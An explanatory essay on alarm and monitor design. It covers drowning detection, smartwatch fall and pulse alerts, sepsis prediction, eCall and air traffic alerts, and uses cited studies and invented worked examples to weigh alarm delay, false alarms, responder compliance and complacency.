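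The physiology suggests that waiting an extra 15 seconds sometimes matters. In the dog experiment, blood pressure fell sharply 130 seconds after submersion on average, and reached zero at 262 seconds. Suppose a swimmer stops moving after 71 seconds and a lifeguard takes 20 seconds to reach her once the alarm sounds. With a 15-second timer, the lifeguard arrives at 106 seconds, which is 24 seconds before the average fall in blood pressure. A 30-second timer delays the arrival to 121 seconds and cuts that margin to 9 seconds. Results in dogs may not apply to people, and in some dogs the fall came as early as 78 seconds.

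Cardiac arrest outside hospital gives a rough upper estimate of the harm from waiting, because the chance of survival falls by 7–10% for every minute without resuscitation. At that rate, a 15-second delay would lower the chance of survival by about 2%. At the invented pool, with one submersion in five years, that would mean one extra death in 250 years. Across 250 such pools, it would mean one extra death a year, which is small but hard to describe as no effect.

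The guideline is still reasonable. A system that takes 30 seconds but detects twice as many bodies in a crowded pool will save more people than a faster one. But the wait should be justified by extra detections and fewer false alarms, so a maker whose system is equally reliable at 15 seconds has no good reason to wait for 30.

### Watches that wait before calling

Apple's watch alerts the wearer as soon as it detects a hard fall. If the wearer then stays immobile for about a minute, it starts a 30-second countdown with an increasingly loud alert, then calls the emergency services. The call comes about 90 seconds after the fall, which is a very small delay for someone with a broken hip who might otherwise lie there all night.

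If the watch detects that the wearer is moving, however, it waits for an answer and doesn't call by itself. This prevents many needless calls from people who stumble and get up. It also means that if a woman is writhing in pain, or crawling in confusion after a blow to the head, the watch won't call for help unless she asks it to or later lies still.

Shi (2025) announced that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared a feature on Google's Pixel Watch that detects loss of pulse. *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3* (Shah and Sunshine, 2025) describes the feature's three checks, which are designed to take less than a minute together. The watch first checks for a sudden large drop in the pulse signal while the wrist is still. A trained model then estimates the probability that the pulse has stopped. Finally, the watch switches on extra lights and sensors to check for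 a weak pulse it may have missed. This sequence avoids false alarms, and it also saves battery because the first check uses sensors that are usually running anyway.

If all three checks suggest that the pulse has gone, the watch vibrates and asks whether the wearer is all right. After about 15 seconds it adds a loud sound and begins a countdown of about 20 seconds, and then it tries to call for help. The whole sequence can take a minute and a half, about as long as Apple's. By the estimate above, a delay that long in a cardiac arrest reduces the chance of survival by roughly 11–16%. But many victims collapse with nobody nearby, and without the watch there would often be no call at all.

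*Automated loss of pulse detection on a consumer smartwatch* (Shah, Chen and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports that the feature detected 67% of simulated arrests, in which a tourniquet cut off the blood supply to the wrist. Checking in stages misses some arrests because a real arrest has to pass every check. For example, three independent checks that each passed 87.5% of arrests would together pass 67%.

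Volunteers who wore the watch in daily life had one unintentional emergency call in 21.67 user-years. At that rate, a million wearers would have about 46,000 such calls a year. If they also had 500 detectable arrests a year, there would be about 140 false calls for every true one. But the estimate rests on a single event, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one call in 4 user-years to one in 850. Google should by now have far better figures from its customers.

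The detection rate is uncertain for a different reason. Real arrests are so rare that the researchers had to imitate them. They compared the imitation with patients whose hearts doctors had briefly stopped to test an implanted defibrillator, and the pulse signal at the wrist looked similar. In *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch*, van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues (2026) give what they believe is the first detailed account of a watch detecting a spontaneous arrest outside a medical procedure, but it covers only one case.

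### Asking "are you all right?"

Both watches check for a response from the wearer before calling for help. In one of Google's studies, responsive wearers cancelled 15 of 16 check-ins. If a person without a pulse never answers, silence is about 16 times as likely in an arrest as in a false alarm, so it multiplies the odds of an arrest by about 16. With so few check-ins, the true factor could be as low as three. Waiting about 35 seconds lowers the chance of survival by perhaps 4–6% in relative terms, which seems justified because it prevents most needless calls.

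The question works well for cardiac arrest because a person in cardiac arrest can't answer. It works less well when someone in danger can still say "I'm fine". A person bleeding inside the skull may feel well at first, and an older man may dismiss a true alarm because he is embarrassed, confused, or doesn't want to trouble an ambulance crew.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 people set off a fall alarm and ten of them need help. Three of those ten dismiss the alarm, as do 85 of the 90 who are unhurt. The chance that someone needs help then rises from 10% to 58% if they don't answer, and falls to 3.4% if they dismiss the alarm. That 3.4% may be too low to send an ambulance, but it is high enough for a daughter to phone. Apple's watch records a detected fall unless the wearer replies that there wasn't one, so a family or carer could ask about it the next day.

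An automatic answer can also be wrong. On Google's watch, movement cancels the first check-in, and a person in cardiac arrest may jerk briefly. Google limits this risk by ignoring movement during the final countdown, when the wearer has to tap the screen to cancel the alert. But movement in the first 15 seconds could still end the sequence before the countdown starts.

A pool monitor can't question a swimmer under water, so a lifeguard has to look. On a hospital ward, a nurse can ask a patient how he feels, but a patient with early sepsis may honestly say he feels no worse than yesterday.

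### Lead time in sepsis

A sepsis monitor has hours to raise an alarm, and more laboratory results may arrive in that time. Its lead time is the time between the alarm and when clinicians would have acted anyway. An alarm that comes after they have started treatment, as many of the first Epic model's alarms did, has no lead time and is useless even when correct.

A very early alarm is also hard to use, because the doctor may find no fever, no obvious source of infection and nothing abnormal in the blood tests. She then has to choose between giving antibiotics to someone who probably doesn't need them and waiting for clearer signs, which is what she would have done without the alarm.

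In the following invented example, a monitor starts with 100 patients, five of whom will develop sepsis. As results come in, it can rule out more of the other 95. A false alarm does one unit of harm, and a true alarm is worth less the later it comes.

| When the alarm sounds | True alarms | False alarms | Value of each true alarm | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours before doctors would act | 5 | 95 | 20 | 5 |
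| 4 hours before | 5 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 1 hour before | 5 | 5 | 3 | 10 |
| After treatment has started | 5 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last alarm has by far the best precision, but it is the only one that does more harm than good. The earliest gives the most warning but is worth little, because it sounds for 95 patients who have no emergency. This is the expected-cost rule applied to a benefit that shrinks over time. The best time to sound the alarm is when waiting longer would start to lose more value than it gains by avoiding false alarms.

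A hospital can also bring that moment forward by taking extra measurements. If the score begins to rise eight hours ahead, the monitor could prompt a nurse to repeat the patient's blood pressure and temperature within the hour, without suggesting antibiotics yet. Those readings would arrive before the next routine round, so the monitor's prediction could reach the same certainty sooner.

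## How false alarms change the response to real ones

False alarms may lead people to ignore real ones, but the worked example on thresholds used a guess for the size of that effect. Studies of the effect among students in laboratories and air traffic controllers at work have produced conflicting results.

Compliance is how readily a person acts when an alarm sounds. Reliance is how far a person relaxes their own watch while the monitor is silent. Joachim Meyer drew this distinction in papers from 2001 and 2004. A lifeguard who runs to the poolside at every alarm has high compliance, and one who stops scanning the water between alarms has high reliance. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler set out how sensible people would behave. Their compliance would depend only on precision, the share of alarms that are real, and their reliance only on how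 often silence is correct. False alarms would then make them slower to answer alarms but no less willing to trust silence.

### Answering alarms as often as they are true

Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with aircraft cockpit alarms. The alarms were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students answered alarms at roughly the rate at which they were true, so they answered about half when half were true. The other 10% answered all or none.

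Answering alarms only as often as they are true, which psychologists call probability matching, is a poor strategy. If 75% of alarms are true and someone answers 75% of them at random, she makes the right choice 62.5% of the time, but she would be right 75% of the time if she answered every alarm. When only 25% of alarms are true, matching means ignoring three out of four real emergencies.

With exact matching, responders would answer the same share of alarms as are true, and they would miss almost all rare emergencies. At the best threshold in the worked example, the monitor caught 77 emergencies out of 100, and one alarm in 150 was true. Responders who answered one alarm in 150 would reach about one emergency in 200. They would reach more with the strictest threshold, which caught only ten emergencies in 100 but made half the alarms true. They would then answer half the alarms and reach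 five emergencies in 100.

Real responders are unlikely to match their response rate to an alarm's precision that closely, since a lifeguard who answered only one alarm in 150 would soon be fired. The experiment by Bliss and colleagues is good evidence that false alarms reduce compliance, but it included no alarm with a precision below 25%, so it can't show how far compliance falls when nearly every alarm is false.

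### False alarms compared with misses

*On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the two kinds of error directly. The researchers asked 32 students to keep a drifting ball on target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was hard to read. In half of the 80 trials the gauge went out of its safe range, and the student had to press a key. One group had no help. The others had an automated aid that spoke when it detected a failure, and the researchers told them what kind of mistakes to expect from it.

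| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Response time on true-alarm trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.91 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.41 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.69 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.37 seconds |

(The group with no aid had no alarms, so its figure comes from the equivalent trials.)

Both imperfect aids were right in 60% of trials, but students with the false-alarm-prone aid responded to real failures almost twice as slowly as students with no aid. They seem to have checked the gauge before answering, since they accepted 93% of the true alarms and only 35% of the false ones. Students with the miss-prone aid answered every true alarm and caught about 95% of the failures that the aid missed.

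Dixon and colleagues' conclusion that false alarms do more damage than misses may not hold for a pool. The students had the gauge in front of them and expected a failure in every second trial, so it was fairly easy to catch what the aid missed. A lifeguard who sees one submersion in five years probably won't catch 95% of a monitor's misses. A delay of 1.3 seconds is a large effect in this experiment, but it would hardly ever affect whether a swimmer survives.

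### When false alarms damage trust in silence

The false-alarm-prone aid never missed a failure, so students could safely have ignored the gauge whenever the aid was silent, but they kept checking it. They controlled the ball less well than students with the perfect aid, even in trials with no failure and no alarm. The false alarms had reduced their reliance as well as their compliance, so the two are not as separate as Meyer proposed.

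One possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses and conclude that the whole system is bad. Wiczorek and colleagues tested this by making both errors equally obvious. Sixty students searched blurred grids of nine digits for a 3, after a red cue indicated that it was present or a green cue indicated that it was absent. After every trial, they learned whether they had been right.

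The asymmetry persisted, as making the green cues less accurate had no effect on how students responded to red ones. But when 75% of red cues were correct instead of 95%, students gave the green cues no measurable weight, although 90% of the green cues were correct in both groups. The researchers suggest that people may fear missing a target more than raising a false alarm, so any doubt about the system makes them look harder for themselves. In this study, however, students in every group would have done better by simply obeying the cues.

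This side effect could be welcome at a pool with lifeguards, who should be watching the water anyway, but it is less welcome on a ward that bought a monitor to save nurses' time.

### Controllers who ignored alarms safely

Air traffic controllers receive a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to fly too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar records for 497 of these alerts at five facilities and found that 47% were false. Yet facilities with more false alerts did not have more late or missing responses to true ones, and their aircraft did not come too close more often. Controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert appeared.

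*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), an earlier study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), found even more unanswered alerts. It examined 607 conflict alerts. Controllers did not respond to 62% of those in high-altitude airspace and 44% of those nearer airports, and no operational error followed any of the unanswered alerts. In 67% of the cases where controllers did act, they had done so before the alert. The researchers estimated that 81–87% of the alerts were nuisance alerts, a broader category than false alarms because it includes correct alerts that gave the controller no new information.

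This is the best evidence against assuming that an unanswered alarm was neglected, but it is weaker evidence that false alarms do no harm. Five facilities are too few for a reliable comparison, and they may differ in other ways, such as how busy they are. None of the roughly 300 unanswered conflict alerts in the FAA study ended in an error, but by the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. The FAA had also asked for the study because of several incidents in which controllers seemed not to have responded properly.

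Controllers also have an advantage over many responders because they are already watching the same aircraft on radar. A lifeguard can also see the pool, but a call handler may have only a silent phone line to judge from.

False alerts were also much less common in these studies than they would be at a pool. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers a more extreme case, a system in West Africa where experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts over 11 months to be false. Two true alerts were too few to measure whether controllers had become slower to answer them. Most operators of emergency monitors will also have too few true alerts to measure this.

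### Alarms on hospital wards

Devices in adult intensive care produce about 820 alarms per patient per day, and more than 80% need no action, according to *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework*, a 2026 study. That is about one alarm per patient every 105 seconds. Most come from equipment such as heart monitors, pumps and ventilators, but the nurse who gets a sepsis alarm has to deal with those too.

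An alarm can be correct and still need no action, as when a monitor reports a brief rise in heart rate that will settle by itself. *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets* (2025) explains that the international standard for medical alarms calls an alarm actionable if staff should intervene within a certain time to prevent or counteract deterioration.

*Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* (2025) cites studies in which over 60% of alarms got no timely response. If four alarms in five need no action, many of those non-responses may have been harmless, as they were in air traffic control. The more important figure is how often staff fail to respond to a real emergency, which does sometimes happen. The same paper reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, recorded 98 cases of alarm-related harm between January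 2009 and June 2012, including 80 deaths, and that the real number may be up to ten times higher.

A doctor at Saint Louis University Hospital estimated that staff responded to 50–60% of sepsis alarms within 30 minutes, and said that staff turnover at a teaching hospital made this harder to improve (*Using predictive analytics to gauge sepsis risk*, CAP Today, 2019). In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support* (2026), hospital clinicians rarely found that sepsis alerts were accurate or gave them new information.

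Clinicians who dismiss an alert may still act on it. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* describes a non-urgent alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients, which clinicians overrode 742 times out of 1,243. In 650 of those cases, they said they would repeat the measurement, review the chart or talk to the patient. Some may not have done so, but a hospital that counted all 742 alerts as ignored would exaggerate the problem.

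### Tiredness, disbelief and lack of time

Hospital papers often put every unanswered alarm down to "alarm fatigue", which hides differences that matter for choosing a remedy.

Some staff become so used to alarms that they stop noticing them. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) calls this "conditioned inattention" and considers it more dangerous than deliberately dismissing an alarm. In a survey of British nurses cited in *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, those who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than ten. This is consistent with conditioned inattention, but the nurses were describing their own behaviour, and those with more alerts may also have had sicker patients. The obvious remedy is fewer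 alarms, and *Alarm fatigue mitigation through nurse empowerment* says the main cause of false alarms is limits that don't suit the patient's condition.

Other staff notice the alarm but decide that it is probably false. When precision is as low as the Epic Sepsis Model's was at Michigan, they will usually be right. Neither rest nor reminders to take every alarm seriously will change their minds. They need alarms that are more precise or that provide information they don't already have.

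A nurse may also believe an alarm but be unable to leave another patient. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses*, a review from November 2026, notes that intensive care nurses often have to choose between simultaneous alarms from several patients. More precise alarms would free some of her time, but she may still need a colleague to help her respond.

A hospital can get some idea of why staff respond slowly to alarms from its logs. If responses slow down mainly when several alarms coincide, the staff probably lack time. If staff respond promptly to alarms with high scores and leave those with low scores, they are probably using their judgement. If they are equally slow to respond to both on a quiet shift, habit is the more likely explanation.

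### Automatic calls to emergency lines

False alarms from cars, phones and watches take up the time of people who never chose to use the monitor. The best figures come from eCall, a system in newer European cars that phones the emergency services after a crash or when someone presses a button. Mesimäki, Sintonen and colleagues (2026), in *Impacts of the eCall System in Finland*, and the RAC Foundation's *Two thirds of eCall activations are false alarms* (2025) give these shares of false or unnecessary calls:

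| | Automatic calls | Button presses | All calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finland | 55% | 94% | 81% |
| United Kingdom, 2024 | about a third | about three quarters | about two thirds |

In both countries, manual calls were less reliable than automatic ones. Common reasons in the UK include misuse of the button, poor design and demonstrations at car dealerships.

Mesimäki and colleagues estimate that automatic eCall saved one life in Finland from 2019 to 2023. Traficom, the transport agency that commissioned the study, says the researchers did not identify any particular accident in which the system prevented a death. The benefit should grow as more cars carry eCall, but the number of false calls will grow too.

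False eCalls take up little staff time on average, even where most eCalls are false. The RAC Foundation estimates that the UK has had about 230,000 false eCalls since 2018. If each took two minutes, they would take up about 1,100 hours a year, less than one full-time job for the whole country. Euro Security's *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes* (2025) reports that the control centre in the German city of Augsburg received about 350 eCalls in a year, roughly one a day, and that more than 75% were false.

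Averages, however, hide the days with unusually many false alarms. In December 2022, one emergency centre in Colorado received 71 automatic crash calls in a weekend from skiers' phones and watches, as MacRumors (2022) reported. A burst like that can delay a caller with a real emergency. Route Fifty's *Call centers continue to field AI-generated 911 calls* (2025) warns that American centres, many already short of staff, face a growing number of devices that call automatically.

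A call also takes much more work to resolve when nobody answers the handler's questions. In Oregon, an officer has to find the caller if nobody picks up when the centre rings back, according to OPB's *Oregon's 911 system sees 40% jump in accidental calls* (2023). Near Olsberg in Germany, a lost phone sent an accident alert, apparently because it hit the ground. Rescue services searched the area intensively and found no victims, as heise online's *eCall system* reports. They had little choice but to search, since an unconscious driver would not have answered either.

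Euro Security reports that control centres treat every incoming call as real at first. This rule keeps the cry-wolf effect from harming people who need help. However, other callers may have to wait while staff handle a false alarm from a watch, and neither the watch's maker nor its owner bears the consequences of that delay.

### Remedies, and the misses they can cause

Each common remedy for alarm overload can cause a real alarm to go unanswered. An operator should check for these new misses before concluding that a quieter ward is an improvement.

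Allendoerfer and colleagues, like Swets and colleagues, recommend graded alarms. In the worked example, an operator could keep the threshold that catches 77 emergencies out of 100 and add a siren for the strongest readings, chosen so that about half the sirens are true. Even responders who answered each grade of alarm only as often as it was true would then reach between five and six emergencies in 100, instead of one in 200. But the siren would sound for only ten of the 77. The other 67 would trigger a low-grade alarm, and only one in 175 low-grade alarms would be true. If staff learn to ignore these, they will miss most of the emergencies the monitor catches. *Integrating clinical decision support systems* reports that graded alerts have proved feasible at single hospitals, which is encouraging but doesn't show that they help patients elsewhere.

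Pausing alarms after one is dismissed reduces repeats, but it can also suppress an alarm for a real emergency, as in the Boston sepsis data. Allendoerfer and colleagues propose a safer version for air traffic control, in which a suppressed alert returns automatically once the situation meets further criteria. A pool monitor could do something similar. If a lifeguard cancels an alarm for a teenager holding her breath, the monitor should mute alarms only for that swimmer, and only for a few seconds, because she might black out.

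Sending alarms to a dedicated team first can spare other responders from false ones. Some Finnish eCalls go first to a private service centre, and only 1.9% of the calls these centres passed on to the emergency services were unnecessary. Mesimäki and colleagues warn that this extra step may cause delay. The 1.9% also excludes calls the centres didn't pass on, so real crashes could have been missed without affecting the figure. Home alarms for older people often work the same way. In *Impact of COVID-19 Restrictions on Elderly Mobility and Emergency SOS Alarm Responses*, 216 Czech clients set off 4,409 alarms, nearly all by pressing a button, and only 16.6% of them needed the monitoring centre to intervene. Without that centre, relatives or ambulance services would have had to sort through the rest.

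On a hospital ward, one person at a desk can filter the alarms. Goshen Health in Indiana sends its sepsis alarms to unit secretaries, who take them to a doctor or other clinician for confirmation, and the nurse then starts treatment. *Beyond the Alert* (Biesack, 2026) reports that adherence to the standard treatment steps improved by 11% in the first 15 months. The article relies on a case study from a software vendor, and other changes at the hospital could have contributed. The arrangement helps staff who are short of time more than staff who doubt the alarms. It also adds two handovers at which an alarm can get stuck, for instance when the secretary is at lunch.

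The most direct way to counter disbelief is to show the reason for an alarm. A sepsis alarm could display the blood result that raised the score, and a pool alarm could show an image of the swimmer. Dixon and colleagues' experiment gives this some indirect support. The students could check the gauge, and they rejected most false alarms and accepted nearly all the true ones, but they also took longer to respond.

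The new risk is that a true alarm may come with an unconvincing reason. A doctor may attribute a fast pulse to pain after surgery when it is an early sign of sepsis. A lifeguard could easily misread a small picture on a watch, as bystanders in the drowning videos seemed to misread what was in front of them. Unless the image clearly shows that the swimmer is safe, the lifeguard should go and look.

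## Why people watch less closely while a monitor is silent

Even a pool monitor that gives five false alarms a day is silent for nearly the whole day. During that time the lifeguard has to watch the water as carefully as if there were no monitor. Few people can do that for long under any conditions, and a silent monitor gives them a reason to try less hard.

### Watching for something that hardly ever happens

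In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth had volunteers watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. After the first half-hour they missed more of the jumps. Researchers later found a similar decline in other monotonous watching tasks.

Lifeguards seem to have the same problem. Sharpe and Smith (2024), in *Influence of Vigilance Performance on Lifeguard Gaze Behaviour*, showed 108 working lifeguards an hour-long animation of 32 swimmers. A swimmer drowned every five minutes, 11 in all, each taking 30 seconds to sink. Lifeguards with more than 100 months of experience kept up their detection rate until about the 35th minute. Those with one to eight years of experience were already doing worse by the second drowning. Novices, with a year or less, spotted about a quarter of the drownings at first and none from the sixth onwards.

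Fading attention may not explain the whole decline. Every lifeguard saw the same drownings in the same order, so some of the later ones may have been harder to see. The researchers also didn't count false alarms, so they couldn't tell whether a lifeguard had stopped noticing drownings or had become more reluctant to respond. These problems are less likely to account for the difference between the groups. Over the whole hour, the most experienced lifeguards' detection rate was 44 percentage points higher than the novices'. More than half of the roughly 6,000 lifeguards in ukactive's 2019 survey had less than two years' experience.

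People also miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they can look for as long as they like. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of bags containing a target from 50% to 1% in a simulated baggage search, the miss rate rose fourfold, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) found the same effect in experts. In *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's ordinary screening work over nine months. The radiologists missed a much larger share of those cancers than when they later read the same 100 images in one session, where half showed cancer.

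In *No stone unturned*, a 2026 study, volunteers turned virtual cubes to look for a letter T. They missed more Ts when Ts were rare, although they searched for just as long. So people's tendency to give up sooner when they expect to find nothing can't fully explain why they miss rare targets.

"Rare" in these experiments usually means between one target in 100 and one in ten. The invented pool has one submersion in five years, so a lifeguard there who looked over her zone every ten seconds would make nearly 8 million scans for each submersion. Nobody can run a laboratory experiment on that scale, so we can only guess how large the effect is at a real pool.

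WIRH's *Research Summary* (2023) describes an analysis of 15,737 observations from 2005 to 2010, in which 78% of lifeguards spotted a submerged dummy within 30 seconds. In another study it covers, lifeguards detected 77% of the swimmers in trouble in video clips of a wave pool, compared with 64% for people with no lifeguard training. The 77% probably overstates how well lifeguards do on a quiet day, because participants in a video study know that somebody is likely to get into trouble soon.

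In ukactive's survey, 81% of lifeguards said that having very few swimmers made the job easier, though older and more experienced lifeguards were less likely to say so. An almost empty pool makes a body easier to see, but it also gives the lifeguard less to keep her alert.

### Reliance and complacency

Some reliance on a monitor is sensible, since a hospital may buy one so that its nurses can spend less time checking patients who are probably well. Reliance becomes dangerous when people trust the monitor so much that they stop noticing its mistakes. Raja Parasuraman and other psychologists call this automation complacency. The 2024 review *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development* reports that automated advice can change where people look and make them cross-check information less often.

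In *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024) asked online volunteers to look for a T among similar shapes. Volunteers who had no help found about 74% of the Ts. Other groups had a mock AI aid that drew a box around any T it detected. When the aid missed a T, its users often missed it too.

| Aid's judgements that were correct | Users' judgements that were correct | Ts missed by the aid that users found |
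|---|---|---|
| No aid | 80% | – |
| 70% | 91% | 66% |
| 80% | 93% | 67% |
| 90% | 96% | 52% |

The aid improved people's overall performance but made them worse at finding the Ts it missed. The loss may be larger than these figures suggest, because the aided groups were online workers with a record of careful work and the unaided group was not. When Matzen and colleagues repeated the test with ordinary volunteers and an aid whose only errors were misses, users found 37% to 48% of the Ts it missed. Comparing this result with that of the unaided volunteers probably exaggerates the loss, because the researchers excluded more than a third of the unaided volunteers, mainly for poor performance, but only about an eighth of the aided ones.

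A T appeared in 60% of those images, so they tested reliance on an aid, but not when targets are rare. Patterson and Kunar (2024) tested reliance with rarer targets in *The message matters*. They asked 152 students to search mammograms, one in ten of which contained a cancer, with help from a simulated aid. For some students, the aid displayed a message only when it detected a possible cancer. For others, it also displayed an all-clear on every remaining image. The students who saw all-clears relied on the aid more and missed more cancers overall.

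In one of the four versions, however, students missed more of the cancers that the aid had flagged than of those it hadn't. This is the opposite of what over-reliance would produce, and the researchers could not explain it. The study also had no group working without the aid. Still, the result is some evidence that showing nothing is safer than showing a reassuring message.

Professionals can be misled in the same way. Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues (2023), in *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, gave radiologists chest X-rays with sham AI results. The "AI" called four X-rays normal although they showed cancer. The radiologists missed these cancers 2.7% of the time without the AI result and 21% to 33% of the time with it, depending on how the result was presented. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the study had only five radiologists and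 four such X-rays.

It is less clear whether lifeguards do the same. ukactive's literature review found warnings that pool monitors give lifeguards a false sense of security, but little evidence for them. Unlike a radiologist, a lifeguard isn't deciding whether to agree with a verdict on one image. A monitor could affect her more subtly, by leading her to check the deep end every 30 seconds instead of every 15.

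### How much to infer from silence

How far a person can safely relax depends on how much the absence of an alarm lowers the risk. By Bayes' rule, silence multiplies the odds of an emergency by

(1 − detection rate) ÷ specificity

In the 2021 Michigan data, the first Epic Sepsis Model detected 33% of patients with sepsis and gave no alarm for 83% of patients without it. The absence of an alarm therefore multiplied the odds of sepsis by 0.67 ÷ 0.83, or about 0.8. A patient's risk of sepsis was 6.6% before anyone looked at the score and 5.4% if there was no alarm, so a nurse who saw no alarm had almost as much reason to check the patient as before.

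The next table shows what would have happened with a better detection rate and the same specificity.

| Detection rate | Sepsis cases with no alarm | Risk for a patient with no alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 33% (the real figure) | 1,709 | 5.4% |
| 60% | 1,021 | 3.3% |
| 80% | 510 | 1.7% |
| 95% | 128 | 0.4% |

If a monitor detects 95% of emergencies, a nurse could reasonably spend more of her time on other patients. A monitor with a lower detection rate would look much the same on her screen, so somebody has to tell her which one she has.

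She could not easily work it out from experience, and a lifeguard would find it even harder. At the invented pool, a monitor that catches 80% of submersions would miss one every 25 years on average. A lifeguard who worked there for two years would have at most about an 8% chance of being on duty for a miss, and could leave the job convinced that the monitor never fails.

People who overestimate a monitor's accuracy may catch fewer of its mistakes. When the aid in Matzen and colleagues' experiment was right only half the time, some volunteers still thought it was more accurate than that. On the images where it was wrong, they answered correctly 67% of the time, compared with 85% for volunteers who had judged its accuracy correctly. The two groups did equally well when the aid was right, so general carelessness seems less likely to explain the difference.

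Silence is also uninformative at the start of every emergency. When a pool-floor system is silent, it means only that the system has not detected anyone lying still for the length of its timer. A child may be getting into difficulty at that moment, when a lifeguard could still reach the child before they lose consciousness.

### Combining a lifeguard and a monitor

A monitor can make a pool safer even if it makes the lifeguard less attentive. Suppose, with invented figures, that a lifeguard alone catches 70% of emergencies in time and a monitor catches 80%. If their misses are independent, both miss 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% of emergencies, so together they catch 94%. If the lifeguard then relaxes and her own rate drops to 40%, both miss 0.6 × 0.2 = 12%, so together they catch 88%, which is still much better than the 70% she caught alone.

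Some swimmers are worse off, though the average doesn't show it. Suppose the 20% of emergencies that the monitor misses all happen in its blind spots. The totals for 100 emergencies are the same as before.

| | Lifeguard alone | With monitor, full attention | With monitor, reduced attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 emergencies in view | 56 | 80 | 80 |
| 20 emergencies in blind spots | 14 | 14 | 8 |
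| All 100 | 70 | 94 | 88 |

The chance that a swimmer in a blind spot gets help in time fell from 70% to 40% after the pool bought the monitor. If the blind spot is the shallow water where small children play, which some systems can't cover, the monitor makes adults safer but children less safe. Overall, 18 more people in 100 get help in time, so the pool has good reason to keep the monitor, but it also has reason to put a lifeguard beside the shallow water.

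With a weaker monitor, the lifeguard and monitor together can catch fewer emergencies than the lifeguard did alone. If she goes from catching 70% of emergencies to 40%, the monitor has to catch at least half of all emergencies to make up for the drop. If it catches only 40%, the pair catches 64%.

#### Failing in the same conditions

The 94% figure assumes that the lifeguard and the monitor fail independently, which is unlikely to be exactly true. In ukactive's survey, 96% of lifeguards said that sun glare made their job harder, and 92% said the same of a busy pool. Glare and crowding can also impair pool monitors.

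Suppose half of all emergencies happen in good conditions and half in bad ones. The lifeguard catches 90% in good conditions and 50% in bad, so her average is still 70%. The monitor catches 100% and 60%, so its average is still 80%. Together they catch every emergency in good conditions, but in bad ones they both miss 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. Overall, they catch 90%, so they miss ten emergencies in 100 instead of six. In the extreme case, where the lifeguard also misses every emergency that the monitor misses, they catch only 80%, the same as the monitor alone.

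A buyer should therefore prefer a monitor whose weaknesses differ from the lifeguard's. An underwater camera can detect a body that surface glare hides from the poolside, so it complements a lifeguard better than an overhead camera that has a slightly higher detection rate but is also hampered by glare.

The same reasoning is a strong argument against the first Epic Sepsis Model. Its score tended to follow doctors' suspicions, so it was least likely to help the patients whom doctors had overlooked, and those patients most needed a second check.

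#### When nobody answers

The monitor's 80% catch rate also depends on someone acting on every true alarm, and false alarms make people less likely to respond. If the lifeguard's own catch rate has dropped to 40% because she is watching less closely, and she responds in time to only half of the true alarms, the monitor's effective rate is 40% and together they catch 64% of emergencies. With these figures, she has to respond in time to at least five in eight true alarms for the pool to be as safe as it was without the monitor.

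The worst combination is a lifeguard who responds slowly to alarms and also watches less closely while the monitor is silent. Frequent false alarms may make this less likely, because they tend to reduce reliance on the monitor's silence as well as compliance with its alarms. A lifeguard may respond promptly but watch less closely when false alarms are rare, and respond slowly but watch more closely when they are frequent.

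### What lifeguards say about it

About 540 of the lifeguards in ukactive's survey had worked at a pool with a drowning detection system. Seventy of them had been on duty when it alerted them to a drowning casualty. The table gives the share who agreed with each statement.

| Statement | All users | Alerted to a casualty | Never alerted to one |
|---|---|---|---|
| There are too many false alarms | 64% | 74% | 62% |
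| I would rather lifeguard with the system | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| I can respond more quickly with it | 40% | 53% | 37% |
| I don't concentrate so hard with it | 17% | 15% | 18% |

Most users disliked the false alarms, and most still wanted the system. A lifeguard might accept several pointless alarms a day in exchange for some protection against missing a drowning child. One user said that the false alarms "keep you focussed on the pool", which fits the laboratory finding that false alarms reduce reliance.

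The 17% is the figure most relevant to complacency, and it is probably too low. Lifeguards have a reason not to admit to concentrating less, even in an online survey. They may also be unaware of it, because people are poor at noticing their own lapses of attention. One respondent had not realised how much the team relied on the system until it broke for two weeks and they needed more lifeguards on every shift.

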